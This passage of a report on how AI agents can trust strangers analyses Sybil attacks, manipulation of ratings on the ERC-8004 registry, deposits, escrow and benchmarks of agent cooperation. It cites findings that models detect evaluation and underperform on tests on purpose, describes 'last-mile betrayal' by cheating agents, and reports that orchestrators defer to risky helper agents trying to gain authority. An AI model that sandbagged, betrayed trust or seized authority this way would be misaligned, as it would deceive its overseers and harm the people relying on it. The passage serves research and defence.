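- If the seller also gives all its trust to Ann's agent, the seller's score is 0.044.
- If the seller creates a second identity and the two rate only each other, its score is 0.105.

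The false identity more than doubles the seller's score, but a thousand more false identities would add nothing, because trust enters the group only through the 10% from Ann's agent. In a simple average, each false rater adds to the effect. To cheat EigenTrust, a seller has to win trust from agents that others already trust, for instance by making a few honest sales. The algorithm also assumes that an agent that sells good data gives honest ratings, which may not be true.

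EigenTrust disadvantages newcomers because it gives an agent that nobody has rated a trust score of zero, the same as one that everybody has learned to avoid.

A draft standard for Ethereum takes a simpler approach. An agent qualifies if a chain of endorsements leads to it from a gatekeeper the buyer has chosen, and every endorsement in the chain is strong enough. Several weak endorsements don't add up to a strong one. The gatekeeper can also reject any agent, which blocks every chain that runs through that agent. Endorsements are attached to transferable names, so a cheat that buys a trusted name also gets its endorsements. The draft recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days.

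One chain of endorsements is enough to qualify, so one careless endorser can let in a cheat. The cheat can then endorse any number of its own identities until the gatekeeper notices and rejects it.

### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

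A buyer that has no such authority can test identities by giving them work that one machine couldn't do. For example, it can send each identity a random number and ask for other numbers that, when hashed with it, give a result ending in twenty zero bits. Finding an answer takes about a million attempts, but the buyer can check it with a single hash. If ten identities return ten answers within a short time limit, they would seem to be running on ten machines.

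Douceur proves four limits on this method:

1. A cheat with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 100 participants.
2. The buyer has to test everybody at the same moment. Otherwise one machine can pass the test under one name after another, with no limit.
3. Letting accepted identities vouch for others makes matters worse. If five vouchers are enough, two cheats with the combined power of seven minimal machines can get five identities accepted. Those five can then vouch for any number of others.
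4. Honest participants have to coordinate their tests. If 100 of them test at different times and five vouchers are enough, a cheat with one minimal machine can get 20 identities accepted.

Markets for AI agents are far from meeting these conditions. Some sellers run on a cheap rented server and others in a data centre, and their customers leave ratings months apart.

The authority can be informal. Douceur describes a storage system that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on whoever assigned those addresses. Such hidden reliance is fragile, because a change in how internet addresses are assigned could remove the protection without anyone changing the storage system.

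### Why newcomers have to be treated worse

Even a cheat with only one identity at a time can drop it when its record turns bad and return under a new one. This is called whitewashing. Friedman and Resnick asked how much cooperation is possible when anyone can do this for free.

In their model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 0. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After every round, some players leave and new ones take their places.

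If names are permanent, players can safely cooperate with everyone except those who have just broken the rules. If names are free, a player can cheat, change its name and be welcomed as a newcomer. The players could instead agree to stop cooperating for good if anyone ever cheats. That would strongly deter cheating, but one player accidentally pressing the wrong key would end all cooperation.

In a more robust arrangement, newcomers always cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them. This gives players a reason to keep a good name, because anyone who gives it up is treated as a newcomer again. If 10% of players leave in each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time for this to work, which wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would produce.

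Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does much better. Established players must do better than newcomers by a wide enough margin, or players would gain by cheating and starting again as newcomers. The least wasteful way to create that margin is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Limiting newcomers to tiny deals at first is more wasteful, because both sides lose the gains from larger deals.

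Newcomers face different kinds of disadvantages until they build a reputation. Friedman and Resnick report that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

In the data purchase, a seller earns $600 more by sending a worthless file than by cleaning a real one. Starting under a new name has to cost about that much to make cheating and then changing names unprofitable. If buyers paid newcomers $800 instead of $1,000 for each of their first three sales, each new name would cost $600. An honest newcomer would also lose $600, which is more than its $400 profit on an ordinary sale.

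This discount would deter an established seller from cheating, but not a cheat that takes $800 under a new name each time. A buyer can guard against that by following the card traders' rule and making the newcomer deliver first.

Suspicion also does social harm. Friedman and Resnick retell the story of a girl who spent months deceiving an online group for parents of premature babies. Afterwards, members agreed to give a coordinator information to prove they were such parents. Many people stopped posting, and the atmosphere put off some newcomers.

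An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter cheats may also keep out honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick therefore prefer "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. An intermediary gives each person at most one identifier for each market, and others distrust anyone without one.

The identifier doesn't have to reveal who owns it. The applicant's software disguises a new public key before the intermediary signs it, then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the key. The intermediary knows that the applicant has an identifier but not which one.

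This would solve the problem in their model, but it needs an authority that can tell whether two applicants are the same person. It is also harder to apply to companies, since a cheat can get another identifier by setting up a new company.

### How ratings work on an open registry

ERC-8004, the open registry for agents on Ethereum and related blockchains, shows what happens when names are nearly free and anyone can leave a rating. Its design has three parts:

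- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it.
- The Reputation Registry stores ratings.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store the results of independent checks, such as hardware attestations or proofs of computation.

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains, so a buyer had only identities and ratings to judge an agent by.

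| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
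| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry doesn't let an agent's owner or authorised operator rate it, but an owner can get round this by sending a little money to a new wallet and posting the rating from there.

To find reviewers controlled by the same party, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first funds and flagged groups that shared a source. A shared source is evidence of common control but not proof, since a platform that sets up wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. The method can also miss a cheat that funds each wallet from a different source.

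Some groups of reviewers behave in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three in four of their scores were exactly 70.

Among agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The agents that looked most real were more likely to have flagged ratings. On Ethereum, 81% of rated agents with a valid file and a declared service had them, compared with 26% of all rated agents.

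An agent's score on one blockchain is also a poor predictor of its score on another. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the two scores were essentially uncorrelated. If ratings measured how good an agent was, the scores should have agreed at least roughly.

### What a usable score would need

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score must meet for a buyer to be able to rely on it even if some raters are dishonest. They conclude that ERC-8004's ratings, as deployed, meet none of the four.

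The first is that the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale. The registry accepts almost any number and lets raters write their own label for what it measures. Some ratings run from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries with values above 100 record revenue. Even ratings with the same label can't always be compared. On Ethereum, the middle half of the scores labelled "review" ranges from 4 to 86, apparently because some raters use a 5-point scale and others a 100-point scale.

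A score must also be robust, so that a few dishonest raters can't move it to any value they choose. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, which a single extreme rating can move to any value. If an agent has ten ratings that average 85, an eleventh rating of 140 raises the average to 90, and one of −850 lowers it to zero. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one more rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that average to zero.

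Limiting ratings to a maximum makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of top ratings it needs to reach a target *t* is

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*), rounded up,

where *v* is the highest rating allowed. With ten ratings averaging 85, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 10 × 5/10, or 5. The result checks out, since ten ratings of 85 and five of 100 average 90. Among agents with ratings that seem to use a 0 to 100 scale, the median agent needed only one more top rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88%, depending on the blockchain, needed five or fewer.

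The third condition is that every rating comes from a real interaction that others can verify. ERC-8004 lets a reviewer attach proof of payment but doesn't require or check it. Reviewers may have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues looked on Base for any payment by each reviewer, to anyone, of the type that the x402 protocol uses. They found none for 93.8% of reviewers, who wrote 94.9% of the ratings.

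Finally, manipulating a score must cost more than a cheat can gain from it. One rating on Base costs a fraction of a cent, but among agents whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times as much. In the data purchase, four false ratings would be enough to bring a new seller above the buyer's threshold under the beta formula. They would cost about one cent on Base and could win $1,000.

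### Defences and repairs

ERC-8004's designers expected buyers to choose which reviewers to count and which labels to compare, rather than rely on the plain average. They also expected other services to calculate better scores from the public data. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate the reviewers didn't exist yet. A buyer can choose to count only reviewers it trusts, but at first contact it may not know any.

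What appears to be an earlier version of the specification, on Ethereum's standards site, has two rules that are missing from the contracts Xiong and colleagues studied. It limits scores to between 0 and 100, and it requires an agent to sign a permission before a customer can rate it. The limit would stop a single extreme rating from ruining a record, and the permission would stop outsiders from giving bad ratings to an agent they have never dealt with. But the permission rule would also let an agent choose who rates it, and a dishonest agent would give permission to its own fake customers. According to the specification, requiring permission only partly reduces spam.

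Xiong and colleagues shared their findings with the protocol's proposers and recommend six changes for its next revision:

1. Define one standard test of whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail it from searches.
2. Fix the unit, range and direction of each label, with one standard label for an overall rating.
3. Replace the plain average with a median or similar measure, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
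4. Require each rating to refer to a verifiable payment or task, or at least show how many do.
5. Make influence more expensive as the value at stake grows, for example with a deposit that dishonest raters lose.
6. Group reviewers by who funded them or by verified identity, and cap the influence of each group.

Some projects already do part of this. Nuwa, a modified version of the protocol, limits ratings to between 0 and 100. A service called Helixa calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average, but this helps only buyers that use it. Xiong and colleagues haven't built or tested their full set of changes.

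The changes would need to be used together. A median stops one extreme rating from deciding the score, but an agent with ten honest ratings can raise its median to 100 by adding eleven false ratings of 100, for about three cents on Base. Requiring proof of payment doesn't help much by itself, because a cheat can pay itself and lose only the transaction fee.

A marketplace could make false sales more expensive by keeping part of each payment. If it kept 2%, a false sale of $1,000 would cost the cheat $20. The four false sales the cheat needs would cost $80, much less than the $1,000 it could steal from one buyer. The marketplace would have to keep more than 25% of every sale to make the four cost more than that. With a 2% fee, the buyer could instead insist on more than fifty past sales of that size, but an honest newcomer wouldn't have them.

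## What can an agent do when the evidence is not enough?

An honest new seller has no long sales record. A buyer's agent may therefore run every practical check and still estimate the probability of honesty to be below the 0.80 it needs. It can then refuse or propose different terms. The threshold depends partly on how much a dishonest seller could take, which the buyer can partly control through the terms.

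### Changing the terms

Suppose the buyer pays $500 in advance and the other $500 after checking the file. A dishonest seller can now take only $500, while an honest deal still gains the buyer $250. The buyer therefore needs a probability of only 500/750, or 0.67, that the seller is honest, down from 0.80, even though it has learned nothing new about the seller.

Some of the risk moves to the seller, which can't be sure the buyer will pay the second half. If cleaning the data costs $600, an honest seller earns $400 on a completed sale but loses $100 if the buyer never pays the second half. It should accept these terms if it thinks the probability of getting the second half is above 100/500, or 0.20.

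| Paid in advance | Buyer's loss if cheated | Probability of honesty the buyer needs | Seller's loss if the rest never arrives | Probability of payment the seller needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.80 | None | 0 |
| $500 | $500 | 0.67 | $100 | 0.20 |
| $250 | $250 | 0.50 | $350 | 0.47 |
| Nothing | None | 0 | $600 | 0.60 |

A smaller advance also makes cheating less profitable for a seller with real data. If the buyer pays everything in advance, the seller earns $600 more by sending a worthless file than by doing the work. If the buyer pays half in advance, the seller earns only $100 more by cheating, and if the advance is below $400, it earns less than it would by doing the work. A fraudster that has no data will still take whatever advance it can get.

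Payment on delivery protects the buyer only if the buyer can recognise a bad file before paying the rest. If the buyer's check misses one bad file in five, the expected loss to a cheat rises from $500 to $600, and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.71. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent hands over a task only if it can verify the result precisely, and otherwise divides the task into smaller pieces until it can verify each one.

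The buyer could, for example, take the file in ten pieces at $100 each and check every piece before paying for the next. It never has more than $100 at risk, so at the start it needs only a 100/350, or 0.29, probability that the seller is honest. A seller that cheats on the last piece gets $100, but by then the buyer has nine-tenths of the data. Some faults don't show up in a single piece, such as duplicate customer records split between two pieces, so the buyer has to test for duplicates again as the file grows.

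### What a trial can and can't establish

A buyer can also give the seller small jobs first. Suppose it sends thirty small samples and the seller cleans all of them correctly. A seller that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of doing that. The buyer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 10%, if the seller treats the real order the same way as the samples.

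An agent that plans to cheat on a $1,000 payment will still do small jobs well, because they take little effort and lead to that payment. Hu and Rong call a version of this "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up a good record on small transactions and then cheats on a large one.

Suppose 60% of sellers are honest and competent, 20% are careless, and 20% are strategic cheats. A careless seller cleans each sample correctly 80% of the time, so it has about one chance in 800 of passing all thirty. Honest sellers and strategic cheats always pass. The trial removes nearly all the careless sellers and raises the probability that the seller is honest from 60% to about 75%, but a thousand more samples would barely raise it further.

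At 0.75, the buyer still shouldn't pay the full $1,000 in advance. It can pay half in advance and half on delivery, which requires only 0.67 and gains it $62.50 on average. The buyer needs both the samples and the split payment, because the samples alone don't justify paying in full upfront, and 0.60 is too low even for the split payment. To leave the buyer with a gain, the thirty samples must cost it less than $62.50 in total.

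A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, even if its operator hasn't told it to. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which leading language models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which models deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Checks the seller can't predict

A test works better if the seller can't tell it from ordinary work. When a company sends its own records for cleaning, it can plant sixty records with known errors among thousands of others. A seller that skips 5% of the records at random has only about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of cleaning all sixty planted ones. The planted errors have to look like the real ones, or the seller can fix only the planted ones and skip the rest.

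For a finished dataset, the buyer can run a random check on the very file it is about to buy:

1. The seller hashes all 10,000 records into a tree, as in an append-only log, and sends the buyer the signed root.
2. The buyer's agent picks sixty record numbers at random.
3. The seller sends those records with their inclusion proofs, and the buyer checks them against another source, such as a postal address list.
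4. After payment, the buyer checks that the whole file produces the same root.

The seller must commit to the file's contents before it knows which records the buyer will choose. If 5% of the records are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Because the sample comes from the $1,000 file itself, a seller can't pass the check by being honest only about small orders.

A seller can still pass the check, take the money and never send the rest, although the buyer would then hold a signed root as evidence. The sample is also unlikely to reveal duplicates. If the file contains 500 duplicated pairs, there is less than a 2% chance that the sixty chosen records include both copies from even one pair.

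A regular customer can audit a seller's orders at random. If it audits one order in five, chosen after delivery, the seller can't safely cheat on any of them, whereas a thorough audit of only the first order gives the seller a reason to do that one well. A single bad order still has an 80% chance of escaping the random audit, so the penalty for getting caught has to be large.

### Starting small

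An agent can expose some of the cheats that pass a trial by raising the stakes gradually. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) analyses long-term partnerships in which neither side knows whether the other will cooperate or betray it, and both choose together how much is at stake. In the most efficient arrangements, partners generally start small and let the stakes grow. Good and bad partners quickly become distinguishable, and two good partners can come to cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the start.

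The speed at which the stakes grow makes the difference. Suppose a company plans to buy data regularly and roughly doubles its order each time, paying in advance:

$16, $31, $63, $125, $250, $500, then $1,000 for every later order.

The seller keeps 40% of the price if it does the work. If it sends a worthless file, it keeps the full price, but the buyer never returns. A short-term cheat with only a one-in-four chance of still being in business for the next order earns $16 by cheating on the first. If it delivers the first order honestly and cheats on the second, priced at $31, it earns on average 0.40 × $16 + 0.25 × $31, or about $14. Waiting longer earns even less, so it cheats on the first order and the buyer loses $16.

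A seller with a 90% chance of staying in business after each order does better by being honest. Once it reaches the $1,000 orders, it can expect $4,000 in future profit if it stays honest, compared with $1,000 if it cheats.

If the buyer goes straight from a $16 order to a $1,000 one, the short-term cheat can expect about $256 by delivering the first and cheating on the second, so it delivers the first. Trusting it because of that delivery is the same mistake as relying on thirty cheap samples. To make this cheat better off cheating on the smaller order than waiting for the larger one, the buyer has to keep each order below 2.4 times the one before.

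The buyer must raise its orders more slowly to expose a more patient cheat early. A seller with a 50% chance of staying in business would deliver every order in the doubling sequence and then cheat on the $1,000 order. To make it cheat on the first order, the buyer would have to raise its orders by less than 20% at a time, and would need at least 23 increases to get from $16 to $1,000.

The schedule is also hard to stick to. After one honest delivery, both sides would like to jump to the full amount, and a cheat that expects the jump will wait until then to cheat. Watson notes that the outcome differs from the quick separation under a strict test of whether partners would want to renegotiate.

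Rauch and Watson study business partners who try a small project before a larger one, and link this choice to risk and to the cost of searching for a partner. Small orders delay human partners by months, but two agents could complete seven of them in an afternoon if the buyer has a use for the data. A company that needs only one dataset can't build trust through a series of growing orders. If it splits the file into growing pieces, the last piece is about half the file, and the seller has no later order to lose by cheating on it. Equal pieces are safer for a single purchase because less of the file depends on the last delivery.

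Starting with a small order protects buyers less when new identities are cheap. A cheat that can register a name for a few cents can take $16 from one buyer, change its name and take $16 from the next. A thousand names would bring in $16,000. Buyers could make the first order smaller than the cost of a name, but an order that small would be almost useless.

Starting with small orders still deters established sellers from cheating. A seller that cheats on a $1,000 order gains $600 more than it would by delivering honestly. But if every new customer insists on the same sequence, the seller must complete six small orders again under its new name. With a 90% chance of staying in business each time, that costs it about $1,450 in expected profit. Friedman and Resnick point out that models of partnerships that either side can abandon all need some penalty for starting over, and that a slow start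 can provide it.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can deter a seller that has no future business to lose. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *q* the probability that somebody detects and punishes it, and *D* the deposit. The cheat gets *G* and expects to lose *qD*, so cheating doesn't pay if

*D* ≥ *G* / *q*.

If an agent would gain $1,000 by cheating and would lose its deposit 80% of the time, the deposit must be at least $1,000/0.80, or $1,250, to cancel the expected gain. If the buyer audits only one delivery in five and has no other way to catch cheating, the deposit must be at least $5,000.

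A deposit can also compensate the buyer. If a cheated buyer gets its $1,000 back from the deposit 80% of the time, its expected loss from being cheated is $200, and the minimum probability of honesty it needs falls to 200/450, or 0.44.

The buyer shouldn't receive the whole $1,250, because it would make $250 from a successful complaint and might complain about good files. Even if it received only a refund, a dishonest buyer could complain falsely and keep the data for free. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a buyer who challenges a delivery must put up a matching deposit.

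Deposits also cost honest sellers money, because some of their files turn out bad by accident. Suppose this happens with 10% of an honest seller's files, and the buyer detects 80% of those. If the seller loses its $1,250 deposit each time a bad file is detected, it loses an average of $100 per sale, a quarter of its $400 profit. Hu and Rong point out that punishing accidents may drive honest sellers away, but punishing only deliberate fraud leaves careless work unpunished. One compromise is to refund the purchase price after an accident and take the whole deposit only after clear fraud, such as a file that doesn't match the hash the seller signed.

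One deposit can't safely back many deals at once. If a seller takes ten $1,000 orders against a deposit of $1,250, it can send ten worthless files, collect $10,000 and lose at most $1,250. Each buyer may have checked that the deposit existed without knowing about the other nine orders. A program that holds the deposit can prevent this by reserving $1,250 for each open order and refusing new orders when nothing is left. The seller would then need $12,500 to take ten orders at once, which a large company can raise more easily than an honest newcomer.

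Hu and Rong warn that deposits do little against an attacker that will pay to cause damage. A competitor that wants to corrupt a company's customer database may be willing to pay $1,250 to do it.

### Who decides that the seller cheated?

The formula applies only if somebody can establish fault. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees to deposits partly because deposits need an authority to rule on each case.

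Agents can settle some disputes by running a program. Before a sale of data, the buyer and seller could agree that duplicates must make up less than 1% of the records, choose the program that will count them, and record the file's hash. If they disagree later, anyone with the file can check that its hash matches and run the program. A complaint that the data "aren't useful" is much harder to settle.

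Tomašev and colleagues propose that the seller put a deposit into a contract before the work starts. The contract treats the delivery as good unless the buyer challenges it within a fixed period. If a program can't settle the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. An error the buyer finds after the deadline affects only the seller's reputation, so a dishonest seller would try to hide faults that take a long time to appear.

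The judges may be dishonest as well. Mao and colleagues list four ways to corrupt an agent that decides whether a delivery is good enough:

- The seller bribes it.
- The seller registers many judges under false names, so that one of them is likely to get the case.
- The same party secretly runs both the seller and the judge.
- The seller watches for the moment when a blockchain assigns the case and gets its own judge in first.

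The proposed remedies include requiring deposits from judges, choosing panels at random and monitoring for judges that approve unusually often. Panels help only if most of the candidate judges are honest. If the seller controls 20% of the candidates, it has a 20% chance of winning a case decided by one random judge, but only a 6% chance if a panel of five decides by majority vote. If it registers enough false names to control 60%, using the panel raises its chance of winning from 60% to 68%.

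Reid and colleagues recommend that contracts for high-value deals name the arbitrators, the standard of evidence and a cancellation period. They note that this works only at human speed. It also requires paying people, so it makes little sense for a ten-cent purchase and may be too expensive even for a $1,000 one.

### Escrow, insurance and limits on access

In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's $1,000 and releases it to the seller once the file passes an agreed check, so neither side has to trust the other to go first. Some current payment systems for agents work this way. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol from the company Virtuals, in which a third agent assesses the work before the program releases the money. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard, defines the same arrangement as a fixed sequence of steps. AP2 can support escrow in which the money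 stays locked until both parties confirm that the deal is complete. Either party could then refuse to confirm until it gets better terms. For example, a buyer that already has the file could demand a discount.

How well escrow protects a buyer depends on how accurately the evaluator checks the work before releasing the money. If the evaluator wrongly approves 20% of bad files and the service costs $20, the buyer gains $230 from an honest seller and loses $220 on average to a cheat. To break even, the buyer needs the probability that the seller is honest to be 220/450, or about 0.49. This is much lower than the 0.80 needed without escrow, but still well above zero.

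*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which the customer risks only the fee from tasks in which the customer hands over money or authority before anyone can check the result. It recommends escrow for the first type, such as buying a dataset. Letting an agent trade currencies with the company's funds is the second type, and putting a $50 fee in escrow would not protect the customer from losing $20,000 in a bad trade.

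For the second type, Hua and colleagues propose adding an underwriter, in a scheme called the Agentic Risk Standard. The underwriter estimates the risk, charges a premium, may demand a deposit from the agent's operator, and promises to reimburse the customer for specified failures. Building contractors already provide performance bonds for similar reasons. The researchers tested the scheme in a simulation that takes the risk figures as given, so it doesn't show that anyone can price such failures accurately. Three of the researchers work for companies in this business.

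Insurance spreads a loss without making it less likely. Suppose the seller is honest with probability 6/7. The fair premium to cover the $1,000 is $1,000/7, or about $143, and the buyer's average gain is about $71 with or without insurance. If the seller were honest with probability 1/2, the premium would be $500, twice what the buyer could gain. Insurance at a fair price therefore leaves the threshold at 0.80, and the insurer's costs and profit raise it.

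Insurance can still help a company that couldn't survive the loss. An insurer that covers thousands of sales may also know more about the seller than any single buyer does, and if so, a low premium is evidence that the seller is honest. Friedman and Resnick mention the usual drawback that insured people take less care. An insured buyer has less reason to check the seller, and a buyer and seller working together could invent a failed sale and claim for it.

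Limiting a stranger's access reduces the damage it can do, whatever its intentions. The buyer that planned to load the file straight into its customer database needed at least a 0.95 probability that the seller was honest. If it first tests the file on an isolated machine, it can lose only the $1,000 price, and the probability it needs falls to 0.80. When the stranger needs access to the company's records, Tomašev and colleagues recommend permissions that cover only particular rows or operations and expire when the task ends.

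Limits can also protect a company from its own agent. Under AP2, signed mandates cap what the buyer's agent may spend, and Hu and Rong note that the agent never handles the card details directly. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent get its principal's approval before any irreversible or high-value transaction. However, an agent with very narrow permissions may be unable to do the job. Limits can also fail, since software sometimes escapes from an isolated environment.

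| Method | Effect in the data purchase | What it depends on | Main gap | Example for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The seller gets the $1,000 only if the file passes | An honest, competent evaluator | Harm beyond the price | Virtuals' Agent Commerce Protocol |
| Deposit | The seller loses $1,250 if caught cheating | Detection, and somebody to judge disputes | Many deals behind one deposit | Collateral under the Agentic Risk Standard |
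| Insurance | An underwriter repays the $1,000 | An accurate estimate of the risk | Less care, false claims | Underwriting under the Agentic Risk Standard |
| Access limits | A bad file can't reach the customer database | Secure software, narrow permissions | Loss of the price itself | AP2 spending mandates |

An agent can combine these methods. For example, the buyer could put the $1,000 in escrow, have the agreed program test the file on an isolated machine, and ask for a deposit only to cover faults that the test can't find.

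### Which arrangements help language models cooperate?

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to changed incentives as economic theory predicts, comparing several arrangements using the same models and games. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in four games where each player is tempted to take advantage of the others. One was the prisoner's dilemma. Another was the trust game, which resembles an advance payment because one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns or keep them. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points.

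The researchers tested each game alone and with these additions:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent actions. In a fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator choose for them. Everyone knows its rules in advance, for example "cooperate if all players delegate, and otherwise defect".
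- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves wrote the mediators' rules and the contracts and voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if the players accepted it.

In the dataset swap described earlier, two agents that both send real data get 2 each. If one sends junk to an honest partner, it gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Suppose a contract makes the cheater pay its victim 2. The cheater then ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so each agent does better by sending real data, whatever the other does.

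Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable among selfish players under each of these four types of arrangement, as long as further rounds are likely enough in those where the game repeats. In practice, the results were very different. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after better-performing models spread |
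|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | Not measured |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.321 | Not measured |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

With no added mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Models that occasionally cooperated disappeared when there was no mechanism. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that handled the mechanism badly disappeared, and cooperation became nearly universal.

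Tewolde suggests that the difference may come from "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what an arrangement changes and act on it. A contract states the new payoffs openly. With mediation, the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, it has to interpret a history, predict the partner's behaviour from it and then choose a response. The models' written reasoning fits this account. Under reputation, 58% of it mentioned uncertainty about the other players, far more than under any other arrangement. The models also scored lower when they saw the fuller record, so the extra information may have hurt.

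The models barely rewarded good conduct. With reputation in place, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. They did punish bad conduct, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. A seller dealing with such buyers would have little reason to build a good record.

Contracts move points between players, so one side can end up with more than its share, which the average doesn't show. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.138 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.557. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A buyer's agent that accepts whatever contract a seller proposes could have the same problem.

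The ranking is provisional. The researchers ran each combination of models, game and arrangement only three times, so they rely on averages across many combinations. The error ranges for repetition and mediation also overlap. Tewolde stresses that the study compares particular versions of each arrangement. Contracts and mediation may have done well because the models could propose and vote on the rules, and reputation may have done badly because the players had no way to agree on what counted as good behaviour. Stronger models have also come out since the study.

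The games also left out many of the difficulties of dealing with strangers. The records in the reputation games were all true, and the models still used them poorly. The software running the games tracked every move and collected every payment, so no contract ever led to a dispute. Outside the games, a buyer who receives a bad file has to prove that it is bad and then find somebody who can make the seller pay.

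## How well do current AI agents judge strangers?

A buyer's agent can have credentials, receipts and test results and still decide badly. The models in *CoopEval* saw only true records of their partners but used them poorly. In other experiments, some models handled evidence about a partner almost perfectly. Much of the difference comes from the form in which the models receive the evidence.

### Decisions with known odds

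Chu and Huang's benchmark gives every probability and cost, so a program can calculate the best choice at each step. Each of its 324 scenarios has three decisions in a row, such as whether to rely on a partner, test it, help it or take over its work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% (Qwen3.8 27B) to 81.5% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

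The weaker models usually responded to the evidence, but often with the wrong action. Chu and Huang also wrote 36 pairs of situations that differ in what the partner had done or in how its work comes about. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice exactly when it should have in all 36 pairs, but it picked the best action in both situations in only 86.1% of them. In one pair, the best response was to keep the ordinary contract after a partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the performance contract after a success and an even more protective guaranteed contract after a failure.

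In the $1,000 data purchase, an agent with this habit might insist on a deposit, an escrow service and an audit that together cost more than the $250 gain from the deal. When Chu and Huang gave the models the correct probabilities so that they didn't have to calculate them, some errors disappeared but new ones appeared.

### The effect of a familiar name

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how much an agent's displayed identity affects the authority another agent gives it. In their September 2026 benchmark, TrustFork, a model called the orchestrator assigns work to four helper agents. One helper ignores risks, follows an attacker's plan or tries to gain authority, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator sees a label for each helper, such as its model or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers could make these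 labels false.

Researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from eight orchestrators in the GPT, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families. The orchestrators obtained the risky helper's response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversing the labels had a smaller effect on the final action, which the risky response governed in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. The labels may not explain all of this, because the mix of models behind them also changed in the examples the researchers describe.

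Even when another helper's evidence contradicted the risky helper's advice, the orchestrator followed that advice or let the risky helper act in 72.0% of cases on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was nearly perfect when it knew the odds, did this in 48.6% of cases with one set of supporting software and 55.4% with another. Kimi-K2.6 did it every time. Having the orchestrator ask all four helpers, instead of letting it choose how many to ask, cut how often it adopted unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the risk spread to later steps almost as often.

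The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. A buyer's agent should therefore look for contradicting evidence before it pays.

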